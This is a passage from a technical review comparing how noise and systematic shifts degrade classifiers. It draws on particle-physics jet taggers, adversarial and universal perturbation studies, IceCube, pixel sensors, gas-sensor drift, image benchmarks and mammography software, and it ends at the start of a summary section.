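A disturbance can change a classifier's efficiencies without changing how well it separates the classes. *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (2016), a thesis on the ATLAS detector, distinguishes the two effects for a classifier that separates W from Z bosons by the mass of their jets. If a disturbance moves the classifier along its nominal performance curve, the user could have obtained the new efficiencies without the disturbance by choosing another threshold. A move away from the curve is a loss of performance. Poorer mass resolution made the W and Z mass peaks overlap more, which moved the classifier almost perpendicular to the curve, by up to about 5%.

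Yang and colleagues measured only the movement away from the curve. Comparing background efficiencies at the same signal efficiency requires a new threshold for each disturbed sample. To show how much this matters, here are the shares of the background that the 100-feature classifier from the earlier sections accepts with disturbances of 0.1 per feature:

| Disturbance | Threshold kept at 0 | Threshold re-set to keep 97.7% of the signal |
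|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| Independent noise | 2.33% | 2.38% |
| All up | 15.87% | 2.28% |

With a re-set threshold, the noise appears to be the only problem.

Yang and colleagues' uniform shifts multiply every feature by the same factor. In a linear classifier, resetting the threshold would completely undo such a shift. Their network and trees are nonlinear, so some loss is possible, but the "reasonably stable" result is what one would expect from this measure.

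The same recipes make noise look particularly harmful for features whose values are far from zero relative to their spread. One MiniBooNE feature, the ratio of measured to predicted light, should be close to 1. If its natural spread were 0.1, 10% smearing would double its variance and destroy much of its information. A 10% shift would move the feature by one standard deviation, but a linear classifier would lose no performance if its threshold were reset.

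A more general argument applies to nonlinear classifiers. A known shift can be undone by subtraction or division, so the best possible classifier for shifted data performs exactly as well as the best one for nominal data. If a classifier is already the best possible on nominal data, it cannot perform better after a shift when the threshold is re-set. Its performance loss is therefore smallest at zero shift and, for small shifts in either direction, grows only with the square of the shift. At a fixed threshold, the background efficiency usually changes in proportion to a small shift. Noise cannot be undone, and it lowers even the best possible performance.

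The results of Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues (2017) in *Deep-learning Top Taggers or The End of QCD?* fit this argument. Their network identifies top-quark jets from images in which each pixel represents energy in the calorimeter. They multiplied all pixel values by 0.75 or 1.25, a much larger error than any realistic calibration would leave. At a signal efficiency of 30%, background rejection fell by only about 10% when they scaled the energies down and 5% when they scaled them up. A loss in both directions is expected for a nearly optimal classifier. A second network, trained on images whose overall scale varied randomly by about 10%, was even less sensitive.

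Frid and Barak state that they did not retrain the networks, but not whether they recalculated the threshold for each disturbed sample. Their definition of E90 at a false-positive rate of 0.1% suggests that they did. If so, their test cancels any displacement common to all scores, as Yang and colleagues' test does. If they kept the nominal threshold, the false-positive rate could have changed, and neither E90 nor the area would show it, because both describe only the photons. Either way, their results do not rule out a large increase in accepted background under a shift.

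The shifts in some tests also had little effect because the classifiers used energy ratios. Frid and Barak attribute their networks' stability to shower shapes and relative energies, in which a common factor cancels but noise does not. *Deep-Learning Jets with Uncertainties and More* (Bollweg, Haußmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that image-based jet classifiers usually divide each pixel by the total momentum. Such a network cannot respond to a change in the overall energy scale, so testing it with one only confirms that its inputs were normalized.

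To see an effect, Bollweg and colleagues used a network without this step and shifted the energy of only the most energetic part of the jet, by up to 10%. Their network estimates an uncertainty along with each score. For the jet they show, lowering the energy reduced the score and increased the uncertainty, as one would hope. Raising it made the network more confident that the jet came from a top quark, probably because energy is spread more evenly in ordinary jets. The uncertainty estimate therefore does not reveal such an upward shift.

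They then normalised the jet energies and smeared each part of the jet separately. Noise of 20% raised the uncertainty very slightly for top-quark jets and had no visible effect on it for ordinary jets. The shift test tracks the score of a single jet, while the noise test measures the uncertainties of many, so the results don't directly compare the damage done by shifts and noise.

In its test of top-quark jets, the ATLAS Collaboration shifted the energies of particles measured by the calorimeter but left those of charged particles measured by the tracker at their nominal values. This changed each particle's share of the jet's energy, which is an input to most of these networks. That may be why a coherent shift had a visible effect in this test, while scaling all of Frid and Barak's cells by a common factor had little effect. The collaboration re-set the threshold when it compared different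 simulations of top quarks, but it does not specify whether it did so for the detector disturbances. If it did, the energy shift had the largest effect of the calorimeter disturbances even by a measure that makes shifts look less harmful.

The remaining differences between the results come from the sizes of the disturbances. Yang and colleagues matched shifts and noise by percentage, and the ATLAS Collaboration matched them by calibration uncertainty, while Frid and Barak compared a percentage of each cell's energy with a fixed number of MeV. At a fixed threshold, the effect of noise grows faster with its size than the effect of a shift does, so the same classifier can be more sensitive to shifts than to noise at 1% but more sensitive to noise at 20%.

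### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would apply noise and shifts with the same RMS to the same test events and the same trained classifier. It would repeat this at several sizes to measure how quickly performance falls as each type of disturbance grows. A second set of tests would take the sizes from calibration, as the ATLAS Collaboration did. Both sets would disturb the raw measurements and recalculate all other features from them.

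The tests should include more than shifting all features up or all features down. Energies from the calorimeter and the tracker can shift separately, so a test should cover upward and downward shifts of each. For features whose shifts have no known common cause, the tester can draw many patterns that mix upward and downward shifts, and report both the worst and the average result. A gradient-sign perturbation can serve as an approximate upper limit on the effect of such shifts, but not as a model of a miscalibrated detector.

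Most importantly, the results should include the signal and background efficiencies at the nominal threshold, and the background efficiency after resetting the threshold. The difference between the two background efficiencies, together with the change in signal efficiency, shows how much of the lost performance a new threshold could recover, which can't be determined from a single AUC or efficiency.

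Some of the existing tests could supply the missing numbers with little extra work. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 3,300 of Frid and Barak's 3.3 million pions pass the threshold. Random variation in this count is less than 2%, so a test that kept the nominal threshold could detect a 10% rise in accepted background. The ATLAS Collaboration has published its nominal and disturbed data sets, so other groups can test their classifiers on them at a fixed threshold.

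Yang and colleagues trained each classifier ten times, and on nominal data the neural network's background efficiency at 50% signal efficiency varied by about 8% from one run to the next. If each classifier is trained only once, a difference of that size between two networks could easily be due to chance.

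## Shifts chosen to do the most harm

Most of the particle-physics tests described so far fixed the direction of each shift in advance, so they can miss a direction in which the classifier is very sensitive. An *adversarial attack*, as computer scientists call it, uses the trained classifier to search for such a direction. Physicists use the same methods to estimate how much damage an unnoticed error could do, rather than to defend against an attacker.

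The outcome depends heavily on whether the search allows a separate change for each event or looks for one change that does harm when applied to all events. A miscalibrated instrument can only produce the same change to every event.

### Two searches on jet classifiers

Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, attacked two classifiers that tell Z boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. The low-level classifier receives the momentum and two angular coordinates of up to 64 energy deposits per jet, or about 200 features. The high-level classifier calculates four quantities from the same deposits: the jet's momentum, direction and mass, and a measure of whether the jet has two cores. On nominal simulated jets, the low-level classifier has an AUC of 0.88 and the high-level classifier has an AUC of 0.79.

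They measured the damage by its effect on a search for a new signal. If *S* signal events are hidden among a much larger number *B* of background events, the statistical significance of the signal is about *S*/√*B*. Applying a classifier multiplies this by

*ε*<sub>S</sub> / √*ε*<sub>B</sub>,

where *ε*<sub>S</sub> and *ε*<sub>B</sub> are the signal and background efficiencies. This factor is the *relative discovery significance*. A signal efficiency of 50% and a background efficiency of 4%, for example, give 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. At their best thresholds, the low-level classifier reaches about 2.5 and the high-level one about 1.5. A value below 1 means that the search would do better without the classifier.

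The first attack perturbed only the signal jets, in ten small gradient-sign steps that together could change each momentum by at most about 1% and each angular coordinate by at most 0.01. It reduced the relative discovery significance of both classifiers by about 30%. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the experiment would need about twice as much data to make up for the loss. The high-level classifier's best threshold also moved, and its significance at the threshold chosen on nominal simulation fell below 1.

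Nachman and Shimmin also plot the effect of random changes of the same size but give no numbers for it. By the √*d* rule, an aligned change to 200 features could move a linear score up to about 14 times as far as independent noise would.

The slides *AI Safety For High-Energy Physics* (Shimmin and Nachman, 2020) show the effect of such a shift on a single jet with a momentum of 2,000 GeV. The classifier's signal probability rises from 42% to 79%, while the jet's mass changes only from 143 to 142 GeV.

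The second attack was meant to be more realistic, since no detector could adjust each signal jet individually and leave the background unchanged. In the slides, the simulated and real detectors are two functions that turn the same particles into slightly different readings. Physicists try to make the difference between these functions small, and the question in the slides is what would happen "if we tried to do our worst".

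A second neural network learned to alter jets. It applies one fixed mapping to signal and background jets alike, and it can change momenta by at most 2% and angular coordinates by at most 0.02. Training rewarded the network for making signal jets look like background to the classifier. Training also penalised any change to the mass, momentum or classifier score of background jets, because physicists would compare these quantities between simulation and real data.

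At the threshold chosen on nominal simulation, this mapping reduced the low-level classifier's significance by about 25% and the high-level classifier's by about 15%. The high-level classifier relies strongly on the jet mass, which the mapping had to preserve.

The usual checks did not reveal the problem. Nachman and Shimmin treated altered background jets as real data and compared them with the nominal simulation at low classifier scores, where they expected less than 10% of the signal. If two distributions agree, the chi-squared statistic should be close to the number of degrees of freedom. It was 14.7 for 14 degrees of freedom in the classifier score, 25.0 for 40 in momentum and 37.8 for 40 in mass.

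They also found that the low-level classifier was less vulnerable when its training was stopped early. When it performed only as well as the high-level classifier, the mapping hardly affected it. This suggests that the vulnerability comes from the extra information the low-level classifier extracts from fine details of the jets. The trend had exceptions, which they attribute to the random starting weights.

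The mapping is the same for all jets, but it is not an ordinary systematic shift, because a network that sees the whole jet can partly distinguish signal jets and change them more than the rest. Its training rewarded this. An error in the energy scale depends on a particle's energy and direction, not on whether a Z boson produced it. A mistake in the simulated physics of Z decays, however, could affect only the signal.

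### One pattern for every image

In image recognition, the closest counterpart to a systematic shift is a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern added unchanged to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed how to find one. Their program goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not change the network's label for an image, the program finds the smallest extra change that would and adds it to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeds the permitted size, the program scales it back. It keeps going through the set until the pattern changes the labels of enough images.

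The team tested six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They limited the total length of the pattern to 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for an average image. In a photograph with about 150,000 pixel values, this is a typical change of 5 per value on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the labels of 82 to 90% of 50,000 images that the program had not used.

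On one of the networks, CaffeNet, the team compared several kinds of pattern of the same length.

| Pattern of length 2,000 | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 10% |
| Random direction within a sensitive subspace | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

The random pattern can represent either noise or a randomly drawn mixed shift. Averaged over many draws, the share of changed labels is the same whether the tester draws a new pattern for each image or uses one pattern for all of them. The gap between 10% and 85% therefore comes from the choice of direction, not from applying the same change to every image.

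To explain the gap, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the direction from each image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, all these directions lie along one line. For CaffeNet, the directions differed but clustered in a small part of the space of possible images. The second row of the table is for a random direction from the 100 dimensions that best capture this cluster.

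A shared change still has to be much larger than a tailored one. The team estimates that a random change needs a length of about 20,000 to alter the label of a typical image. By the √*d* rule, a change tailored to one image would then need a length of only about 50. The universal pattern has a length of 2,000, about 40 times that of the tailored change and a tenth that of the random one. Testing with tailored changes can greatly exaggerate the danger from errors that all events share.

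Under a universal pattern, most of the images whose labels change end up in a few dominant classes, much as a systematic shift can inflate one class at the expense of another. Retraining one network on images with such patterns gave only partial protection. A newly calculated pattern then changed 76% of the labels instead of 94%, and a second round of retraining brought no further improvement.

Researchers later found simpler ways to build universal patterns. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes one method that needs only a few images and another that needs none. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers have since found universal patterns for networks that locate or outline objects, so the weakness affects more than one design.

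The most harmful shift for one classifier may be fairly harmless for another. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated for one network, VGG-19, did change more than half of the labels in each of the other five they tested, but all six were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies in which patterns made for convolutional networks had limitations on vision transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image.

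A universal pattern, like a calibration error, is shared by all images, but the program can freely set about 150,000 values in the pattern. A camera fault can usually be described by far fewer, such as brightness, colour balance and sharpness. The 85% is therefore a result for the worst shared pattern, and an actual camera fault would have to match that pattern closely to do similar damage.

### Limiting changes to the measurement uncertainty

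Particle physicists have tried to make such searches more realistic by taking measurement errors into account. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, present an algorithm that searches for the most plausible change that would alter an event's classification. For each event, it minimises

(1/*d*) Σ<sub>j</sub> (*Δ*<sub>j</sub>/*σ*<sub>j</sub>)² + (*f* − *g*)².

Here *Δ*<sub>j</sub> is the change in feature *j*, *σ*<sub>j</sub> is its uncertainty, *f* is the score of the originally assigned class after the change, and *g* is the target for that score, usually 0. If altering the classification requires changes that are large compared with the uncertainties, the best solution leaves the event nearly unchanged. With a target of 0, the quantity being minimized is at most 1 for an unchanged event, because a score cannot exceed 1. The optimal changes, each divided by its feature's uncertainty,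 therefore have an RMS of at most 1.

The team developed MiniFool for IceCube, a neutrino observatory with 5,160 light sensors in about a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. In 2024, IceCube physicists reported seven tau neutrino candidates, with 0.5 background events expected. The team used MiniFool to attack the network that distinguishes tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, assuming 10% uncertainty in each recorded light signal. One candidate changed class. The other six changed only when the team raised the assumed uncertainty to roughly 100%, far more than the experiment allows.

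In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically changed class at an uncertainty of 10% or less, while true tau neutrinos changed only at much higher uncertainties. The one fragile candidate therefore resembles a background event, consistent with the 0.5 background events expected. Tailoring the change to each event makes sense here because the aim is to find out how far to trust individual classifications.

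The team also attacked DeepJet, a CMS network with more than 600 inputs that identifies bottom jets. Its AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.887 when they set the uncertainty to 0.03% of the normalised inputs, and to 0.752 when the uncertainty was as large as the inputs. The real uncertainties of so many inputs are hard to determine, so the team used one arbitrary scale for all of them and attached no physical meaning to its value.

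MiniFool's cost function accounts for whether the size of a change is plausible, but not whether its direction is. Random errors of one uncertainty in each feature are normal, but when there are many features, the errors almost never all point in the most harmful direction.

Replacing the separate uncertainties with a covariance matrix, a possible extension that Flek and colleagues mention, would help. Suppose two energies share a calibration error, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.99. Without the matrix, moving both energies by one uncertainty adds 2 to the sum of squares, whether they move in the same direction or in opposite directions. With the matrix, moving both up contributes only about 1, while moving them in opposite directions contributes 200. The algorithm would then favour changes that a calibration error could cause. However, it would still treat each event separately,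 so it could raise the energies in one event and lower them in the next.

### Are one-sided shifts realistic?

Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, object that MiniFool allows one-sided shifts, in which a feature moves the same way across the whole sample. Such shifts visibly distort the feature's distribution, so physicists would notice them when comparing simulation with real data. The paper argues that realistic errors should scatter around zero, with no preferred direction. All nine researchers had also worked on MiniFool.

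Their new search raises the classifier's loss while keeping the histogram of each feature close to the nominal one. It limits each change to three times the measurement's uncertainty, which is 2% for most momenta and 0.1% for angles. A further term penalises the average of *z*², where *z* is a change divided by its uncertainty. Squaring removes the sign, so moving every momentum up by one uncertainty gives the same penalty as moving half of them up and half down by that amount. The search therefore depends on the histogram constraint to prevent one-sided shifts, although the team describes the *z*² term as a penalty on them.

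The team tested three neural networks of different designs and, for each task, a simple selection that uses fixed cuts on a few quantities.

| Task | Network AUC, nominal | Network AUC, disturbed | Signal efficiency of cuts, nominal | Signal efficiency of cuts, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 0.842 | 0.815 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.704 | 0.692 | 57.1% | 56.3% |
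| Missing momentum above or below 60 GeV | 0.668 | 0.658 | 40.5% | 40.1% |

In the first task, the network's signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection fell from 60% to 58%. Another network of the same design could not distinguish disturbed top-quark events from nominal ones. Training on a mixture of nominal and disturbed events removed most of the loss in all three tasks.

These results show that a network can lose performance without any visible change in its individual features. They are weaker evidence that simple cuts are more robust. The share of events that pass a cut on one feature depends only on that feature's distribution, which the search was designed to keep fixed. The search was also designed to find changes that would harm the network, not the cuts. A one-sided shift in jet energy would affect the cuts directly, since the selection for top-quark pairs requires jets above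 60 and 40 GeV. Flek and colleagues also give no results for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the choice of direction.

A calibration error moves all events in the same direction, which is the main problem with their objection. The error averages to zero only over many calibrations, not over the events recorded between two of them. A search that allows only changes that average to zero therefore leaves out the most familiar systematic error in a detector.

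Such a search can also allow changes that no calibration error could cause. The gradient-sign perturbation of 0.1 in the 100-feature example moves signal and background in opposite directions, so the average change is zero if both classes are equally common. The overall standard deviation of each feature shrinks by 1.5%, and the correlation between any two features falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Both changes are smaller than the statistical uncertainty in a sample of 1,000 events. Yet the mean error is about twice as high as under a one-sided shift of the same size.

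Flek and colleagues are right that physicists would notice and correct a large one-sided shift. They might miss a small one, depending on how much data they have and what they compare. Suppose all 100 features read 0.02 too high. In a sample of 1,000 background events, the average of each feature has a statistical uncertainty of 0.03, so no single feature would look wrong, but the fraction of background accepted would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%. Physicists could detect the problem by checking the classifier's average score, which would move by 0.2, more than six times its uncertainty.

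A one-sided shift is easier to detect in a control sample than Nachman and Shimmin's learned mapping, because it affects background events there as much as in the search itself. A realistic test would therefore include one-sided shifts, but only of a size that calibration and control-sample checks cannot rule out.

### Preserving distributions instead of events

In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) also look for harmful changes that standard checks would miss. Their algorithm, CONSERVAttack, tries to preserve the histogram of each feature and the linear correlations between features over the whole data set. It does not limit changes based on the measurement uncertainty of each event.

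Individual events can still change a great deal without changing the histogram. For example, if a signal event has an energy of 60 GeV and a background event 40 GeV, exchanging the two values leaves the energy histogram unchanged, although both values are badly wrong. A calorimeter with an error of a few percent could not produce errors this large.

The reported damage is much greater. Averaged over ten runs, CONSERVAttack changed the predicted class of 89% of events in a Higgs boson data set with 30 features and 67.5% in a jet data set with 87 features. The team judged partly by eye whether the distributions agreed, because their distance measures have no fixed threshold for statistical significance. In the Higgs data, the correlation matrix changed by up to nearly 20% of its overall magnitude.

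In a variant, the team preserved the distributions only in a control region with mostly background events and allowed arbitrary changes elsewhere. This imitates an analysis in which physicists can check their simulation only where they expect little signal. The attack then changed the predicted class of nearly 80% of all events. Agreement in a control region therefore cannot by itself exclude errors outside it, but because the team allowed arbitrary changes there, the 80% figure is little guide to the likely size of such errors.

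The altered events differed detectably from nominal ones. Bechtle and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the altered events, and discarding those it flagged reduced the share of successful changes in the Higgs data to 5–8%. These figures are for altered events that the team made using other training runs of the same classifier.

### What a worst case says about a real detector

A worst-case search is most informative when it finds little damage, because a classifier that withstands every change up to a certain size also withstands any calibration error within that range. But a search on a neural network may miss the worst change, so Nachman and Shimmin call their result only a "lower bound for the upper bound". Their search also could not split particles or add new ones, so it does not cover errors in the simulation of faint extra particles.

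A large loss is harder to interpret, because it proves that a harmful change exists but not that the detector is likely to produce it. Flek and colleagues therefore describe their 2026 results as an envelope within an assumed model of the uncertainties, not as a bias that must occur in nature. Their model excludes one-sided shifts, so the envelope does not cover an ordinary error in the energy scale, which needs a separate test.

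A search could produce shifts more like those of a real detector by varying the calibration parameters instead of the features. It would choose one value for each parameter, apply it to all events and recalculate the features. With two independent energy scales, the tester could try all four combinations of up and down. The reduced description of the ATLAS jet energy scale has 23 terms, which give about 8 million combinations, so a search guided by the classifier would be useful. None of the physics attacks described here is restricted to changes in calibration parameters that apply to all events.

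If all 23 calibration terms are independent and affect the score equally, the √*d* rule applies again, and the worst combination of one-standard-deviation errors moves the score about 4.8 times as far as a typical one. The chance that every term is off by at least one standard deviation in the harmful direction is less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>. The worst case is useful as a limit, but quoting it as an experiment's uncertainty would greatly overstate the likely error.

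Bechtle and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when a worst-case result should count towards a measurement's uncertainty. Physicists would first discard the altered events that the second network recognises. If the remaining damage is no larger than the known systematic uncertainties, and the network flags similar shares of real and simulated events, they need not add any uncertainty. Otherwise they would look for an overlooked source of error, and consider adding an uncertainty if they find none.

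The team tried part of this on real collisions that CMS recorded in 2012. Their network, trained only on simulation to recognise altered jets, accepted about 80% of real events even at strict thresholds, nearly the same share as for unaltered simulated events. The real detector therefore does not seem to produce changes like CONSERVAttack's on a large scale. The result is only weak evidence against one-sided calibration errors, because the network had learned to recognise only changes that preserve the distributions.

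## Results from other sensors

Researchers who test classifiers on other instruments seldom use noise and shifts of equal size. Some of their tests still show how much a shared change in the sensor harms a fixed classifier, and whether rescaling the inputs can prevent that harm.

### A classifier on a pixel chip

Shekar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries*, tested a small neural network designed to run on the readout chip of a silicon tracking sensor. A charged particle that crosses the sensor leaves charge in a cluster of neighbouring pixels. The magnetic field bends the paths of low-momentum particles more, so they cross at a different angle and leave clusters of a different shape. The network is used to classify which clusters come from high-momentum particles and are worth reading out, based on 13 charge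 sums that describe the cluster's shape and the particle's position on the sensor.

The systematic disturbance was radiation damage, which traps part of the charge and changes the cluster shape in every event. The team simulated damage up to the level expected at the upgraded Large Hadron Collider. With weights trained on an undamaged sensor, the signal efficiency fell by about 30 to 60 percentage points from the 88 to 95% that undamaged sensors reach. A chip that kept its old weights would therefore retain only about a third to two-thirds of the tracks it should keep. Retraining at each damage level held the efficiency of the standard sensor within 7 points of its original value, so most of the information had survived the damage.

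Shekar and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the charge in each pixel, with a standard deviation of up to 100 electrons. Simulations of the chip suggest that about 80 is realistic. They report a "considerable drop" in performance but show its size only in a plot. After the classifier was retrained with 100 electrons of noise, its signal efficiency was within 3 points of the noiseless value. They describe both noise and radiation damage as severe, but the two differ in size and kind, so the results do not show which is worse at equal strength.

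One of the largest parts of the simulated noise is a mismatch between the charge thresholds of different pixels. On a real chip, each pixel's error is fixed. Treating the mismatch as random is reasonable because particles hit different pixels in each event, but it would be wrong for a sensor whose events always use the same channels.

The team also set the same pixel to zero in every event to imitate a dead channel. Performance stayed within 1% of normal, wherever the pixel was. So a fault that all events share can be almost harmless if it affects only a small part of the input.

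### Noise and offsets in detector pulses

*Towards energy-insensitive and robust neutron/gamma classification* distinguishes neutrons from gamma rays using electrical pulses from a crystal that flashes when radiation hits it. A Fourier transform splits each pulse into frequency components, and a linear model or a small neural network classifies the result. The hardest test uses 100 neutron pulses and 100 gamma pulses of nearly equal energy. The neural network classified 99% correctly without added noise, 95.5% with white noise at 1% of the maximum pulse height, and 84% at about 3%. On the full test set of 7,723 pulses, the same increase in noise raised errors only from 3 to 39, because most pulses are easy to classify.

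Correlated noise did much less harm than white noise of the same strength. The opposite happened in the 100-feature example, where the correlated noise lay along the classifier's weights. The correlated noise in the pulse test contains only frequencies below about 233 kHz, the estimated bandwidth of the detector, whereas white noise affects every frequency.

The difference may arise partly because the models use the absolute values of the frequency components. White noise therefore tends to raise every component that should be close to zero, so noise that averages to zero in the pulse acts partly as an upward shift in many features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear model has its largest weights at low frequencies, where the correlated noise is concentrated.

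A third test comes closer to a uniform shift. Light sensors sometimes produce pulses without any light. Each of these dark pulses is only about 0.0055 of a digitiser step, but millions occur every second, so together they mainly raise the baseline of every recording by a similar amount. The researchers increased the pulse rate to ten times the maximum in the sensor's specification, and accuracy changed only slightly. A constant offset affects almost only the zero-frequency component, to which the linear model gives little weight. However, the researchers did not match the strength of this disturbance to that of the white noise, so the test does not show that the classifier tolerates an offset better than white noise of the same size.

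A change in gain would have no effect, because the last preparation step scales every pulse to the same total charge. The models may also have been trained on noisy pulses rather than only tested on them, because the paper lists adding noise among the steps that prepare the data for training and testing.

### Gas sensors that drift for months

Chemical gas sensors drift much more than most particle detectors. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012) provides the best-known recordings of this drift, taken from the same 16 metal-oxide sensors during exposure to six gases over three years under tightly controlled conditions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, holds the resulting 13,910 measurements. Users can train a classifier on the early months and test it on later ones, so the drift provides a natural shift test.

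All measurements taken within a short period share the same drift, but the drift differs from sensor to sensor. This resembles a mixed shift that grows with time. It can distort the pattern across the 16 sensors that a classifier uses to recognise a gas.

The standard features remove part of the drift. *Anchor PCA* (2026), which uses the data to test a statistical method, describes eight features per sensor. One is the largest change in resistance from the baseline, and another is this change divided by the resistance during exposure to the gas. The division corrects for drift that scales every resistance equally, but not for a loss of sensitivity to the gas. Suppose a sensor reads 100 kilohms in clean air and 60 in the gas, so the change is 40 and the ratio is 0.67. If ageing raises every resistance by 10%, the change becomes 44 but the ratio remains 0.67. If ageing instead halves the sensor's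 response, the resistance falls only to 80, so the change is 20 and the ratio drops to 0.25.

Lower accuracy in later months may not be due to drift alone, because the mix of gases also changed. According to the counts in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025), one gas accounts for 525 of the 731 measurements in month 10, and month 12 contains only two of the six gases. The accuracy of a classifier that recognises some gases better than others would therefore change from month to month even if the sensors did not drift. A fair test would compare accuracy for each gas separately or weight the gases equally.

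In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) separately simulated gradual drift, random drift, an abrupt change and the failure of individual sensors. They trained on the first 10 of 50 stages and introduced the disturbances afterwards. A network that kept adapting to unlabelled measurements had the highest accuracy in all four cases, which supports adaptation. However, they did not match the disturbances in size, so the results do not rank them by the harm they do. They also plot the accuracies without giving numbers. For the real recordings, they report each method's result on its best-performing gas, so the results do not show how badly drift can affect the others.

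### Brightness and pixel noise in photographs

A change in brightness moves every pixel of a photograph in the same direction, while pixel noise differs from one pixel to the next. In the standard benchmark for such disturbances, ImageNet-C, noise usually does more harm. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives these accuracies for CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text:

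| Change to the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 55.0% |
| Fog | 37.0% |
| Contrast | 17.6% |
| Shot noise (random variation in the light collected) | 14.4% |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixel values) | 13.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.0% |

Adding the same amount to every pixel preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, which image networks use to find edges. The added amount cancels out, as it does in a linear classifier whose weights sum to zero. Pixel noise adds false differences everywhere. Lowering the contrast is also a global change, but it shrinks the differences. If contrast falls to a tenth, an edge of 50 brightness levels becomes one of 5. This is probably why lower contrast does nearly as much damage as noise.

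*SwordBench* (2026) also suggests that noise is the more reliable source of harm. Of the 19 disturbances it considered, only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across networks.

How much harm noise does depends heavily on the network, though. *uTHCD-C* (2026) applies Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 to images of handwritten Tamil characters. Without noise, the accuracies of the three networks below are within 0.1 percentage points of one another:

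| Network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.82% | 97.81% |
| EfficientNet | 97.77% | 84.69% |
| RegNet | 97.73% | 68.35% |

Two other networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, fell to 11.16% and 0.66%. So a ranking of noise and shifts for one network may not hold for another, even if both were equally accurate on clean images.

*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports the opposite result from CLIP's. Its network identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs of the plants, and is 99.57% accurate on undisturbed images. The researchers kept the network fixed and applied five kinds of disturbance to the images, at five levels each. Brightening did the most damage, more than added noise, lowering accuracy by an average of 43 percentage points. Accuracy fell to 90.21% at the mildest level of brightening and 23.85% at the strongest. Darkening lowered it to 23.21%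 at the strongest level.

The difference may come from the training images. CLIP was trained on a very large and varied collection, while a specialised plant data set may cover a narrower range of lighting. A disease classifier may also depend more on colour and absolute brightness than a network that recognises objects by their outlines. Subtracting each image's average brightness would remove a constant offset, except in pixels that have reached pure black or white. The more common practice, subtracting the average of the training set, would leave the shift in place.

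None of these comparisons used disturbances of equal size. The benchmark levels rank severity, so level 3 brightness does not necessarily change pixels by the same RMS amount as level 3 noise. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a brightness shift of 30 would be a fair match for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30.

### Mammograms from new scanners

The networks in the photograph tests choose the class with the highest score. Breast-screening software instead compares one score with a threshold to decide which women to recall for further tests, so even a moderate shift in scores can change its recall rate.

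*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The software would have recalled 6.3% of the women examined with an older scanner model and 10.9% of those examined with a newer model from the same manufacturer. The difference is 46 recalls per 1,000 women, in a programme that detects about eight cancers per 1,000.

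The team then ran the software at two of the services in 2023 and early 2024, without letting it influence care. The initial thresholds came from data recorded around 2016. At these thresholds, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older data.

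New scanners were only part of the cause, since the mix of cases and the readers' own decisions had also changed since 2016. The comparison between scanner models is more direct, but it also involves different women, only 4,692 of whom had images from the newer model.

A Swiss study found larger differences between scanners in use at the same time. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial program to 22,673 mammograms from three scanner models. With the same threshold for every scanner, 23 on a scale of 0 to 100, the program flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens scanner but only 5.0% of those from a Philips scanner. The best thresholds were 37 for Siemens, 30 for a GE model and 16 for Philips. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the average Philips score was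 still about 10 points lower than the others.

Lowering the threshold for the Philips scanner raised the share of cancers flagged from 65.7% to 77.1%, still below the 87.8% for Siemens and 90.5% for GE at their own thresholds. The remaining gap suggests that the scanner did more than shift all scores equally, although the Philips sample had only 35 cancers. The program's developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners.

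Normalising the images does not necessarily prevent such shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues normalised the intensity of every mammogram before it reached their network, yet the balance between sensitivity and specificity still changed on the new scanners. Correcting overall intensity does not remove differences in sharpness, noise and local contrast.

Some changes in settings have little effect. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, the AUC was 0.80 with one scanning sequence and 0.79 with another. A threshold that detected 90% of cases with one sequence detected 86% with the other, and the researchers found no significant difference. When they transferred thresholds chosen for 90% sensitivity between all their data sets, which came from several institutions, the actual sensitivity ranged from 74% to 97%.

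### Where the shift did more damage

The tests differ in the four respects that most affect a comparison with noise:

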